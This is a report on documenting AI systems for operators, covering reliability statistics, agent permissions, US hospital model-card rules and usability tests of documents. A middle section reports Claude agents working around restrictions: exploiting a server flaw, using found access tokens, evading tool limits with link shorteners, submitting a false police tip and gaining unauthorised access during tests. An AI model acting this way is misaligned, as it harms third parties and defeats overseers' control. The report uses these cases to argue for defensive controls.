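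System cards contain information about failures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from coding tests in which evaluators had filled in some of the preceding text. The model took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of these tests, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. In its own monitoring, Anthropic found that fewer than 0.01% of responses circumvented a restriction. The notes also mention a warning to users in the company's Project Glasswing about deploying the model unmonitored.

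An operator can learn from this that the model sometimes does damage and that someone should watch it. Neither figure predicts what will happen at a particular site, because the first comes from artificial situations and the second counts only what the monitoring caught. If a security team's product generates 20,000 responses a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean two circumventions a day, but the team's own tools and permissions could make the number much higher or lower. Test results are also harder to apply to real use if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to Upstox, Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected one.

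### Right once and right every time

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a model will give the same answer tomorrow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

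Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, which requires 16 correct answers. If c of the six attempts at a question were correct, the estimated chance of four correct attempts is:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. One wrong attempt in six gives a result of 5 ÷ 15, or a third. The family's score is the product of its four results, so a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 (96%) scores only 33%.

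| Model, at its highest tested effort | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in four | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% |

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one attempt, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. At least one earlier model had got each question wrong, so these results are not error rates for everyday work. A control room's questions may be easier or harder.

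Suppose an assistant summarises 50 alerts in a shift and each summary has a 97% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.97^50, or about 22%. The average shift has 1.5 wrong summaries, and nothing marks which ones they are. At 99% accuracy, about 61% of shifts would be free of errors. For 95% of shifts to be error-free, the assistant would need to be right 99.9% of the time. Showing that would take about 3,000 tests without an error, by the rule of three.

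It is reasonable to assume that a model's failures on 50 different items are independent. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families of related questions, close to the 77.4% that Kelly and colleagues would have expected if its failures within a family were independent. Independence is a poor assumption for repeated attempts at the same item, though. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, and allowing it four attempts raised that only to 97.9%. If one of its answers is wrong, an operator who asks again will usually get another wrong answer.

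Suppose half of an assistant's errors recur every time and the rest are random. Suppose also that the control room runs each item twice and a person correctly resolves every disagreement. For yes-or-no questions, this raises the chance of getting 50 items in a row right from 22% to about 46%. If all the errors were random, the chance would be 96%.

Asking a different model may help more, but the two models can share a weakness. In one family of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.

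### Settings and surprises

A published score may come from a setting that the customer doesn't use. Developers let customers choose how much effort a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and lower effort usually costs less. These are the shares of families with all 16 answers correct:

| Model | Highest effort tested | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 86.8% |
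| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 63.1% |

If a company chose Astra for its top score but ran it at low effort, its product would be less reliable on this test than one built on Neon. The effect of lower effort also depends on the task. Carbon's score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Kelly and colleagues tested the models without tools or standing instructions, and most commercial products have both.

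Operators can't safely judge an answer by how easy the question seems. People were most accurate on visual questions, where the models were weakest. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. A control-room officer might reasonably trust a model to count the people at a gate but not to follow a long set of rules, when the opposite would often be wiser.

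Many of the mistakes also looked plausible. In about 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. The models didn't reliably express doubt when they were wrong. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Nobody measured how often the models hedged when they were right, so an operator can't treat hedging as a sign of error. But a confident tone is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

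### An agent that sent a false tip to the police

An agent is a model that uses tools to act, such as by filling in a form or blocking an account. Its wrong actions can take effect before anyone has checked them, whereas a wrong summary does no harm until someone relies on it. An agent's documentation therefore also has to cover its permissions, which actions need approval, what it does when something blocks it, and how to stop it and undo its actions.

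Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The page was about an unsolved murder, and the model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description nearby,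 although the page contained no description.

A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps like this. A list of permitted actions is safer because it rules out anything its author forgot. It also has to specify what the agent may use, since the agent can often reach more than its owner intended. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it.

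Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviours were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is useful when a file has moved but harmful when somebody has locked the file on purpose. The agent may not be able to tell the difference, so the documentation should state which obstacles must end the task. Written instructions may not be enough, since Fortune also reports that a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Software that withholds the "submit" function until a person approves is a stronger control than an instruction to wait.

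Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police first heard of it from Anthropic in October, then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the delay unacceptable. A deployer can't undo an action it doesn't know about, so it needs a log of what the agent did and someone to read it.

Even a developer may struggle to find such cases afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A deployer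 should therefore test that a block works instead of relying on a document that describes it.

The October report is better support for rules for agents than for any estimate of risk. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report. Blocking those cases is a necessary test but a weak one, because the developers already knew what they looked like.

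### What to document for an agent

This example is for an agent that investigates intrusion alerts for a company's security team. The entries are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Read network logs and the staff directory; nothing else, even if the agent finds a password or token |
| Approval needed | Blocking an account, disconnecting a computer, or sending any message or form outside the company |
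| When blocked | End the task, record the obstacle and alert the analyst |
| Stop | Any analyst can cut off the agent's access from the alert screen; the team tests this monthly |
| Undo | Restore accounts and connections from the action log; nobody can recall a message once the agent has sent it |

An operator can use the last row to help decide the second. If an agent takes 400 actions a shift and an analyst needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approvals take 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only the 20 actions that are hard to reverse need approval, approvals take 10 minutes, and the analyst is less likely to start approving everything out of habit.

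When an analyst stops an agent, someone also has to check the actions it has already taken. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute and the analyst needs three minutes to notice a fault, that means checking 60 actions, including any the agent left half finished.

### Evaluation Cards and their readers

Published test results are also hard to compare. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a lack of consensus on how to convey information about a model's safety. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Its online tool combines test results from many sources and shows who reported each score, whether someone else could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, and whether the results are comparable.

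The tool has two reader modes. Research mode lists missing settings and differences between test methods. Summary mode, the default, replaces these with plain sentences, such as a statement that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. It also gives each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) three short notes on what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

Separate modes are a good way to serve many readers with one document, but neither of these two is for someone handling alerts. Research mode is for evaluators and researchers, and summary mode is mainly for regulators, policy staff and other non-technical readers. An operator could understand the summary and still not know what to do, because it gives a model's benchmark score rather than a product's performance on a task.

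There is little evidence from users. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy staff from nine organisations. All the policy interviewees said people in their field needed clear conclusions because they had little time. Participants generally reacted positively to the tool, and one called the time it saved "huge". These are opinions about usefulness, and the planned usability tests have not yet shown whether the tool helps readers draw better conclusions.

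The tool's database is more informative. It holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Among 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another tester would need to repeat the result. Records of agent tests always lacked the plan and the limits on the agent. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside party had both reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none.

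That zero may be too low, because the database partly depends on automatic converters and copies of public leaderboards, and could lack a setting that a developer published in a footnote. The gaps still matter because scores often change with the tester. In 94 of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, the scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold.

### How people will use the model, as well as who they are

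"Security analysts, for sorting alerts" would complete the intended-use section of a model card, but analysts can sort alerts with the same model in ways that carry very different risks:

| How the team uses the model | What happens to a mistake | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| It summarises each alert, and the analyst also reads the original | The analyst can notice it | Which details the summaries tend to get wrong |
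| It ranks the alerts, and the analyst reads the top 50 | A real attack may sit unread at number 51 | How often it ranks real attacks too low |
| It closes alerts that it considers harmless | Nobody sees it unless someone checks closed alerts | The share of real attacks it closes, and how to reopen them |

Gong and colleagues propose adding preconditions to model cards, which could cover this. A precondition for the first use might be that the analyst opens the original alert before acting. The developer of a general-purpose model can't write one for every customer, but the company that builds the alert product can, because it decides what the analyst sees. If the deployer later lets the model close alerts by itself, the precondition no longer holds, and the evidence that depended on it no longer applies.

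### What the deployer has to add

The deployer first needs to test the product locally as staff will use it, with the same instructions, tools and effort setting. It could run 100 past cases with known answers four times each. The results should show how many cases the product gets right on the first attempt, how many it gets right every time, and what the cases it always gets wrong have in common. A random sample of past alerts would contain almost no real attacks, so the deployer has to add recorded or simulated attacks and report those results separately.

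A test of this size can reveal serious weaknesses, but it can't establish high reliability. If the product gets 97 of 100 cases right on the first attempt, its true accuracy could be from about 91% to 99%. Its chance of handling 50 cases in a row without an error would then be from about 1% to 60%. Running the same cases again shows whether the errors recur but doesn't narrow these ranges, just as repeated walks by the same volunteers added little to the Corsight test.

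Test results apply only to the model version tested. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but by the time they ran the final tests, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A deployer in that position would be using a model it had never tested, possibly without noticing. The contract should fix the model version for as long as the provider supports it and require notice before any replacement, and the log should record which version produced each answer. The deployer also needs to control changes to its own instructions and tools, which can alter the results as much as a new model can.

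After each change, staff should rerun the saved cases and compare the answers one by one. Two versions could both get 92 of 100 right but fail on different cases, which would leave the operators' guidance out of date even though the score was the same. If 12 cases change and 10 of them go from right to wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

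Some providers won't keep a model version fixed or announce every change. In that case, the deployer can test the product each morning on 20 cases it has almost always answered correctly. If each case has a 99.5% chance of a correct answer, two or more failures on the same morning would happen by chance only about once in 220 days. Staff should therefore treat them as a sign that something has changed and run the full test before relying on the product again.

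## Do people open and understand these documents, and how can that be tested?

An operator may not open a document, may miss the relevant item, may misunderstand it, or may understand it but not apply it to the alert on the screen. Evidence about one of these problems doesn't settle the others. The United States is about to drop a requirement for model cards in hospital software, partly on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened them, but the proposal didn't include a count of how often they did. A 2025 study found that people worked faster and better with a short card than with a long report. Because the study gave them the document, it couldn't show whether they would have opened it on a busy shift.

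### Four tests of one document

Suppose fog covers a warehouse fence. The operators' document has a row for fog, which tells them to turn on the fence sensor because the camera misses too many people. These results are invented:

| Test | What counts as a pass | Operators who get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Opens the document during the fog | 40 of 100 |
| Find | Reaches the row for fog | 32 |
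| Understand | Can explain that a quiet screen no longer means a clear fence | 24 |
| Apply | Turns on the fence sensor | 18 |

A rewrite that made the row clear to everyone who found it would raise the number of operators who turn on the sensor from 18 to 24. Getting everyone to open the document, with nothing else changed, would raise it to 45. A provider that tested only comprehension would therefore miss the larger problem, which is that many operators don't open the document.

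An operator who learned the rule in training can turn on the sensor without opening any document. Safety therefore depends on whether people apply the rule, and the other three tests help explain why some don't.

### Model cards in US hospital software

Many American hospitals use software that makes predictions, such as which patients may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. From January 2025, its HTI-1 rule required certified software that came with a predictive tool to offer users 31 "source attributes", or pieces of information about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built the tool and who paid for it, its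 intended use, its known risks and limits, the data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it.

The attributes also covered out-of-scope use, which many public model cards leave out. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the requirement to a nutrition label in a letter to the office. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the closest the country had come to requiring model cards for clinical AI.

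HTI-1 required developers to provide a plain-language description but let them choose whether to display it directly, put it behind a further click or link to it elsewhere, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A doctor could read a description shown beside a sepsis alert without doing anything, but would have to leave the patient's record to follow a link. Both arrangements met the requirement, but the number of doctors who read the description would probably be very different.

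Hospitals also controlled access. ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) said that who could see the attributes, and where and when, was "a customer-level decision". It urged clinicians to ask their leadership and software developers to show them the attributes, and to make sure their organisation gave them access. Some clinicians may therefore have been unable to open the information or unaware that it existed.

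In October 2026 the office issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes the requirement from 28 December, so it will have lasted less than two years. The rule's stated aims are to reduce the burden on developers, offer flexibility and support innovation (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Developers of predictive tools no longer have to display the attributes, keep them up to date, or manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

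HTI-5 removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The proposal had listed 34 for removal. The office therefore dropped many of its original plans but kept its plan for model cards.

### How strong was the evidence that clinicians ignored them?

The office, then called ASTP/ONC, published its reasoning when it proposed the change in December 2025. It reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It also said it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute.

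That statement doesn't show that nobody opened them, because the proposal describes no survey of clinicians and gives no number of clicks. Without published usage data, there will be no public evidence of use, however many people read them.

The claim about time came from an April 2025 letter by the EHR Association, which represents developers of health record software. Its members knew their customers, but they also had to pay to meet the requirement. EHR Association (2026) later welcomed the final rule's adoption of a number of its recommendations. The claim is still plausible, since a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert has little reason to look up who funded the software. But the letter can't show how many people read the attributes at quieter times.

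Developers could probably have counted how often users open a link to a model card, since at least one can report usage totals for another function. Elsewhere in the same proposal, ASTP/ONC cites figures for a function that lets clinicians compare a patient's record with information from another provider. Customers of Epic, a large software company, had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million health problems.

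The office also expected the attributes to improve care. Its analysis for HTI-1 estimated that more transparent tools for detecting sepsis could save up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would choose more accurate ones. By the end of 2025 it had found no published research showing that the attributes had helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. Again, this is weak evidence that they didn't help, because the first certified products with the attributes had been in use for about a year, and a hospital may take longer than that to choose a new tool, install it and measure its effect on patients.

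According to Nonalgorithmic, the final rule gave three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. Either of the last two could reasonably justify removing a requirement, no matter how many people read the cards. But HTI-5 is not a measurement of how often clinicians read model cards.

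### Readers away from the bedside

Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and that some argued the main readers had always been hospital governance, procurement and safety teams rather than clinicians. The Regulatory Review makes the same argument. Buyers and quality committees needed a standard set of facts to compare vendors and to check a tool after installation. Without it, each hospital has to write its own questions for each product.

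A count of readers can therefore understate a card's effect. Suppose three committee members each open a card once, notice that the developer tested a sepsis tool only in intensive care, and decide not to use it on ordinary wards. The log would show only three openings that year, but the card would have prevented every false alert the tool would have raised on those wards. Similarly, the people who most needed to notice that Essex Police's first equality assessment lacked a hit rate were the few who could order a better test.

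In its proposal, ASTP/ONC mentioned administrators and said the earlier assumption that the attributes would help organisations decide whether to use a tool was incorrect. But it had no more evidence about committees than about nurses. The commenters' reply has a similar gap, because the fact that a committee could use a card doesn't show that many did. A hospital could check whether its own committee uses them by counting how often, in the minutes of its last 20 decisions about AI tools, the committee cited an attribute, asked the developer for a missing one, or changed its decision because of one.

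The argument over HTI-5 comes partly from asking one document to serve people with different jobs. A buyer might need all 31 attributes, while a nurse might need only two lines, such as "Not tested on patients under 18" and "About 1 alert in 5 is correct on this ward." The Regulatory Review proposes publishing the attributes with a version number, in a form software can read. Software could then show the lines relevant to a particular alert on the screen, so the nurse would not have to open anything.

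Hospitals that still want the attributes will have to ask for them in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and ask again at every update. Many control rooms already have to do this, because no law requires their supplier to provide a card. They could also ask the supplier to record how often staff use the card.

### Measuring whether people open a document

A control room can log each time someone opens the document from the alert screen, but choosing what to compare that count with is harder. An experienced operator has no reason to consult the document about an ordinary alert on a clear day, so a low rate across all alerts doesn't necessarily mean the document has failed. Suppose staff handle 4,000 alerts in a month and open the document 12 times, or for 0.3% of alerts. If 40 of those alerts arrived in fog, when staff most needed the document, and they opened it for 10 of them, the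 rate in fog was 25%.

The log will miss people who read a printed copy beside the screen or remember the content from training, but it will include anyone who opens the page, even if they close it two seconds later. The time the page stays open is a rough indication of whether someone read it, although an operator may have left it open while answering the phone.

If almost nobody opens the document in difficult conditions, the supervisor should find out why before concluding that staff don't care. Operators may not know it exists, may lack access, may need six clicks to reach it, or may have opened it once and found nothing useful. The supervisor can check the first three in an afternoon by asking each operator to bring the document up on screen and timing them. The supervisor can just as easily test whether operators can find an item in it, by naming a situation, such as snow on the ground,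 and recording how long each operator takes to point to the right row, or whether they give up.

### A card compared with a full report

Researchers have looked more closely at what happens once people have a document. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues designed a short card on the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. One part gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act. Another covers benefits, risks and their remedies, and technical details. The last gives certifications and ways to report a problem.

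Three focus groups of four people helped develop the card. Each group included at least one AI developer, one compliance expert and one member of the public. Participants first listed what a card must have, should have and could have. They then read a report on an imaginary system that used CCTV footage to identify crime hotspots, and sketched their own versions of a card.

The main experiment took place online with 235 people. They were AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each read about a proposed AI system, in either the card or a full impact assessment report, and then wrote an email arguing for or against it, like those compliance experts send to ethics committees. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. All three groups also strongly preferred the card, and members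 of the public liked it most.

This is useful evidence that a document can be shortened without making people's work worse. Participants had to use the information as well as rate it, and some had no technical training. But the researchers tested a card they had designed themselves. They compared it with a long report, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people do with a card than with no document.

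The task also differs from control room work because participants could write a good email for or against the system, whereas an operator who trusts a camera in fog is wrong. Participants also had only one proposal to consider and no queue of alerts. The results apply more directly to a manager deciding whether to buy a camera system than to the person watching its output.

### Length, numbers and colour

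Bogucka and colleagues also review earlier research that could help with writing documents for operators. In one experiment, by Bracamonte and others, non-experts found longer model cards harder to understand and interpret than a short one. The short card also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy to them. That may not be a fault, since the right amount of trust depends on how good the system is. But it gives a provider who wants its product to look trustworthy a reason to prefer the longer card, even though readers understand it less well.

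Studies have also found that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better when they are given as frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", than as percentages. For the face search system described earlier, a document could therefore state that about 4 in 10 alerts are correct instead of giving a precision of 44%. Shen and others redesigned the table that compares a model's predictions with the truth, like the one for the weapon detector at the start of this report. Non-experts understood it much better when the labels described the actual situation and a flow chart showed which way to read it. For an operator, "weapon present, no alert" would be a better label than "false negative".

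The colour red raises the sense of risk in several cultures, but when people see orange and yellow together, they often can't tell which means more danger. A document that marks its rows "rely", "check" and "withdraw" should therefore avoid using orange for one and yellow for another.

In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan and colleagues interviewed 30 people, first experts in machine learning and AI ethics, then analysts who used models in their work without formal training in the field. Participants thought aloud while they used ordinary cards and interactive versions that let them explore the model's behaviour. The interviews showed the importance of plain language, visual cues and warnings for people without expertise. Interviews are good for finding what confuses readers, but they can't show how often that confusion would lead to a wrong decision.

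None of these experiments tested security operators handling live alerts. The findings about wording probably still apply, because guards and office workers read the same English. The results on speed and accuracy are less likely to apply, because an operator may have to read while the phone rings and more alerts arrive.

### From disclosure to use

HTI-1 required developers to make information available. The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, dated 7 January 2025, also covers usability, and its standard is that users can find the information they need and apply it. The draft has an appendix on evaluating usability and another with an example model card. It also includes an example of a card inside the public summary that a manufacturer files when seeking clearance for a device.

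A card in a public summary can reach buyers, researchers and patients, but a clinician is unlikely to look there during an alert. A manufacturer that published the card there would still need to test the screens and instructions that clinicians see.

The guidance mainly concerns what manufacturers submit before they sell a device. That is a good time to test a document, because if users can't find a warning, the manufacturer can still move it onto the screen or change the product. Testing matters most when the manufacturer relies on the document to control a risk. Suppose a device is safe only if users discard its results for children. If 30% of users miss that instruction, it has not controlled the risk, even if its author finds it clear. Software that refuses to analyse a child's scan would be safer.

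The draft isn't binding, and a final version would have limited force too, because the FDA uses "should" in its guidance for things it recommends but doesn't require. The draft is also about medical devices, so a company that sells gun detectors can ignore it. A control room could still use the same standard, and the test needs little equipment.

### A test for a control room

The test gives operators 12 short scenarios, each with a recorded picture, the alert screen and a time limit of 60 seconds. For each one, the operator chooses one of three answers. "Rely" means following the normal procedure, "check" means consulting another source before deciding, and "withdraw" means ceasing to rely on the camera and starting the fallback. These examples use the conditions table for the warehouse camera:

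| What the operator sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| An alert on a dry night, with the far marker post clear | Rely |
| No alert for an hour in the same conditions | Rely |
| An alert while people crowd the gate at a shift change | Check |
| No alert while headlights hide the gate | Check |
| No alert, with snow on the ground by the fence | Withdraw |
| No alert, with the word "home" missing from the screen | Withdraw |

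Someone has to decide the correct answers before the test, using the site's own measurements. If two experienced supervisors disagree about an answer, the document is probably unclear on that point and needs correcting before anyone tests the operators.

Each answer should be correct in four of the 12 scenarios. An operator who chooses "check" every time then scores only 4, which is the average score from guessing. A test with only difficult conditions would reward operators for distrusting everything. Many scenarios should have no alert, because an operator who misreads a screen without one may never learn of the mistake.

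The test should also resemble a shift. The document should be where staff normally keep it, such as behind a link or on a card beside the screen, and nobody should remind them to open it. A supervisor could phone with routine questions during some scenarios, because an operator who can find the fog row in a quiet room may not find it while taking a call.

### A comparison group

Experienced operators may already know that cameras do badly in fog, so to measure what the document adds, the tester needs a second group who answer the same scenarios after the usual training but without the document. The tester should assign operators to the groups at random, because those who volunteer to use the new document might be keener or more skilled. The groups must not discuss the scenarios until both have finished.

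These invented results come from two groups of 25 operators, each of whom answered four scenarios of each kind:

| Correct answer | Right without the document | Right with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Rely | 82 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Check | 51 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Withdraw | 22 of 100 | 61 of 100 |
| All scenarios | 155 of 300 (52%) | 213 of 300 (71%) |

The document helped most with withdrawal, which operators seldom practise. The small drop in "rely" answers could be chance, but the tester should watch it, because a document that mostly lists faults could make staff distrust a camera that works. Reporting only the total of 71% would hide the most worrying result, that operators with the document still got 39 of 100 withdrawal scenarios wrong. Whether such information improves decisions in real experiments is a separate question.

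To find out why operators answered wrongly, the tester can check the screen recording and ask a few questions after each decision. Asking beforehand would prompt operators to look at the document. Suppose that in 16 of the 39 wrong answers the operator never opened the document, in 11 they opened it but missed the row, in 4 they misunderstood the row, and in 8 they understood it but kept relying on the camera. Rewriting the row could fix at most the 4 misunderstandings. Putting the row on the alert screen could help in the 27 cases where the operator never saw it. In the last 8, the operator may have doubted that they were allowed to withdraw a camera, which only their supervisor can resolve.

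With 25 operators in each group, a tester has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two answers out of 12, if scores typically vary by about 2.5 answers from person to person. Few control rooms have 50 operators, so the provider is better placed to run the test. It can recruit from several customers, although it must then use conditions that apply to all of them. A small site can skip the comparison group and test everyone with the document, which will show which rows its staff get wrong but not how much the document helped.

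### A retest weeks later

An operator who has just read a document will do better than one who read it months ago, so both groups should take a second test about six weeks after the first. The second test needs new scenarios that are equally difficult. The tester can prepare two sets, give half of each group set A first and the other half set B, and swap them for the second test, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for forgetting.

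Suppose the group with the document falls from 71% to 64%, while the comparison group rises from 52% to 55% because of the practice. The document's advantage has shrunk from 19 percentage points to 9. Someone who tested only the first group would see a 7-point decline and might miss that about half of the benefit had gone.

The result can guide how often to retrain. If most of the advantage disappears within six weeks, training every six months will leave staff unprepared for much of the year, and the control room should rely more on prompts that appear when conditions change. The retest should also include a case where the document has changed since training, for example because of a new threshold or because staff moved a camera. People who remember the old version well may do worse on that case than people who remember nothing and look up the current version.

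### What 15 people without an error can show

Usability tests of medical devices often use about 15 people from each group of users. Suppose 15 operators take the snow scenario and all correctly withdraw the camera. By the rule of three used for the Corsight test, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/15, or 20%. The exact limit at 95% confidence is about 18%, because 0.82^15 is about 0.05.

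| Operators tested, all correct | Highest error rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Giving the same 15 people more snow scenarios doesn't solve this, because someone who has misunderstood the rule will probably repeat the mistake.

A test with 15 people is good at finding common problems. If a sentence misleads one operator in five, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will get it wrong. If it misleads one in 20, the chance is only 54%. It makes sense to run a small test, fix the problems it finds, and repeat it with new people. It also makes sense to save large tests for instructions where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

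The calculation is about operators in general, so it suits a provider with many customers. A warehouse that tests all 15 of its operators needs to know only about its own staff. The test shows how each of them answered, but not how they would answer at four in the morning or how the next recruit would answer.

### Why a satisfaction score is not enough

Asking operators whether a document is clear and useful is much easier than testing them, but people can be satisfied with a document they have misunderstood. Suppose a card gives a false alert rate of 5%, and an operator takes this to mean that 95 of every 100 alerts are correct. The operator might rate the card as very clear because it seemed to answer the question in one short line. But in the first weapon detector example, a third of the alerts were wrong at that rate. One test question, such as how many of the next 30 alerts will be real,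 would expose the mistake.

Ratings also combine several opinions. In the experiment by Bracamonte and others, the short card scored higher on understanding and slightly lower on the AI's trustworthiness, so an overall score could favour either version depending on which opinion counted for more. People may rate the camera system's document highly because they like the system, or poorly because they resent being timed.

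Bogucka and colleagues found that people preferred the card and also worked better with it, but they could show that people worked better only because they set a task. Ratings still help predict whether operators will open a document, since they will probably avoid one they find tedious. A control room can collect ratings after the scenarios and compare them with how operators performed. If operators rate the fog row highly but half of them leave the fence sensor off, the row needs rewriting or moving to the alert screen.

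## Does telling operators where a system fails improve their decisions?

It can, but the gains in experiments have been modest and have depended on the task. In one of the clearest successes, a short training session raised people's accuracy at spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs from 77% to 83%. The same kind of training made no difference when people answered exam questions with an AI's help. A warning seems to help when people can recognise the cases it applies to and have something better to rely on.

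### Explaining errors can raise trust too far

Research on this question long predates model cards. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied how people monitor an automated system whose reliability depends on context.

Dzindolet and colleagues reported three experiments in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. They also received an answer from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

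Students who knew why the aid might err relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have. An explanation can make errors seem excusable without helping people spot future ones. A document that explains why a detector mistakes umbrellas for rifles should therefore also state how often this happens and what operators should check.

### An overall accuracy figure

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested the simplest kind of information, a single accuracy score. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 events, the worker made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then switch to it.

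The researchers told some workers nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed each worker their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

Before they saw the screen summarizing 20 cases, workers who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. The summary reduced that to 1.4%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

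A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases. When the model got all of them right, people told it was 90% accurate still followed it more than people told it was 60% accurate. When it got only 55% right, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the accuracy people observed affected how often they followed the model, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

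These are good experiments on how much people rely on a model, but they didn't test whether people relied on it in the right cases. An overall accuracy figure gives an operator no reason to accept one alert and question another. Making the figure easier to understand may not help either. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy clearer but didn't necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or how well people and AI performed together.

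### Descriptions of particular failures

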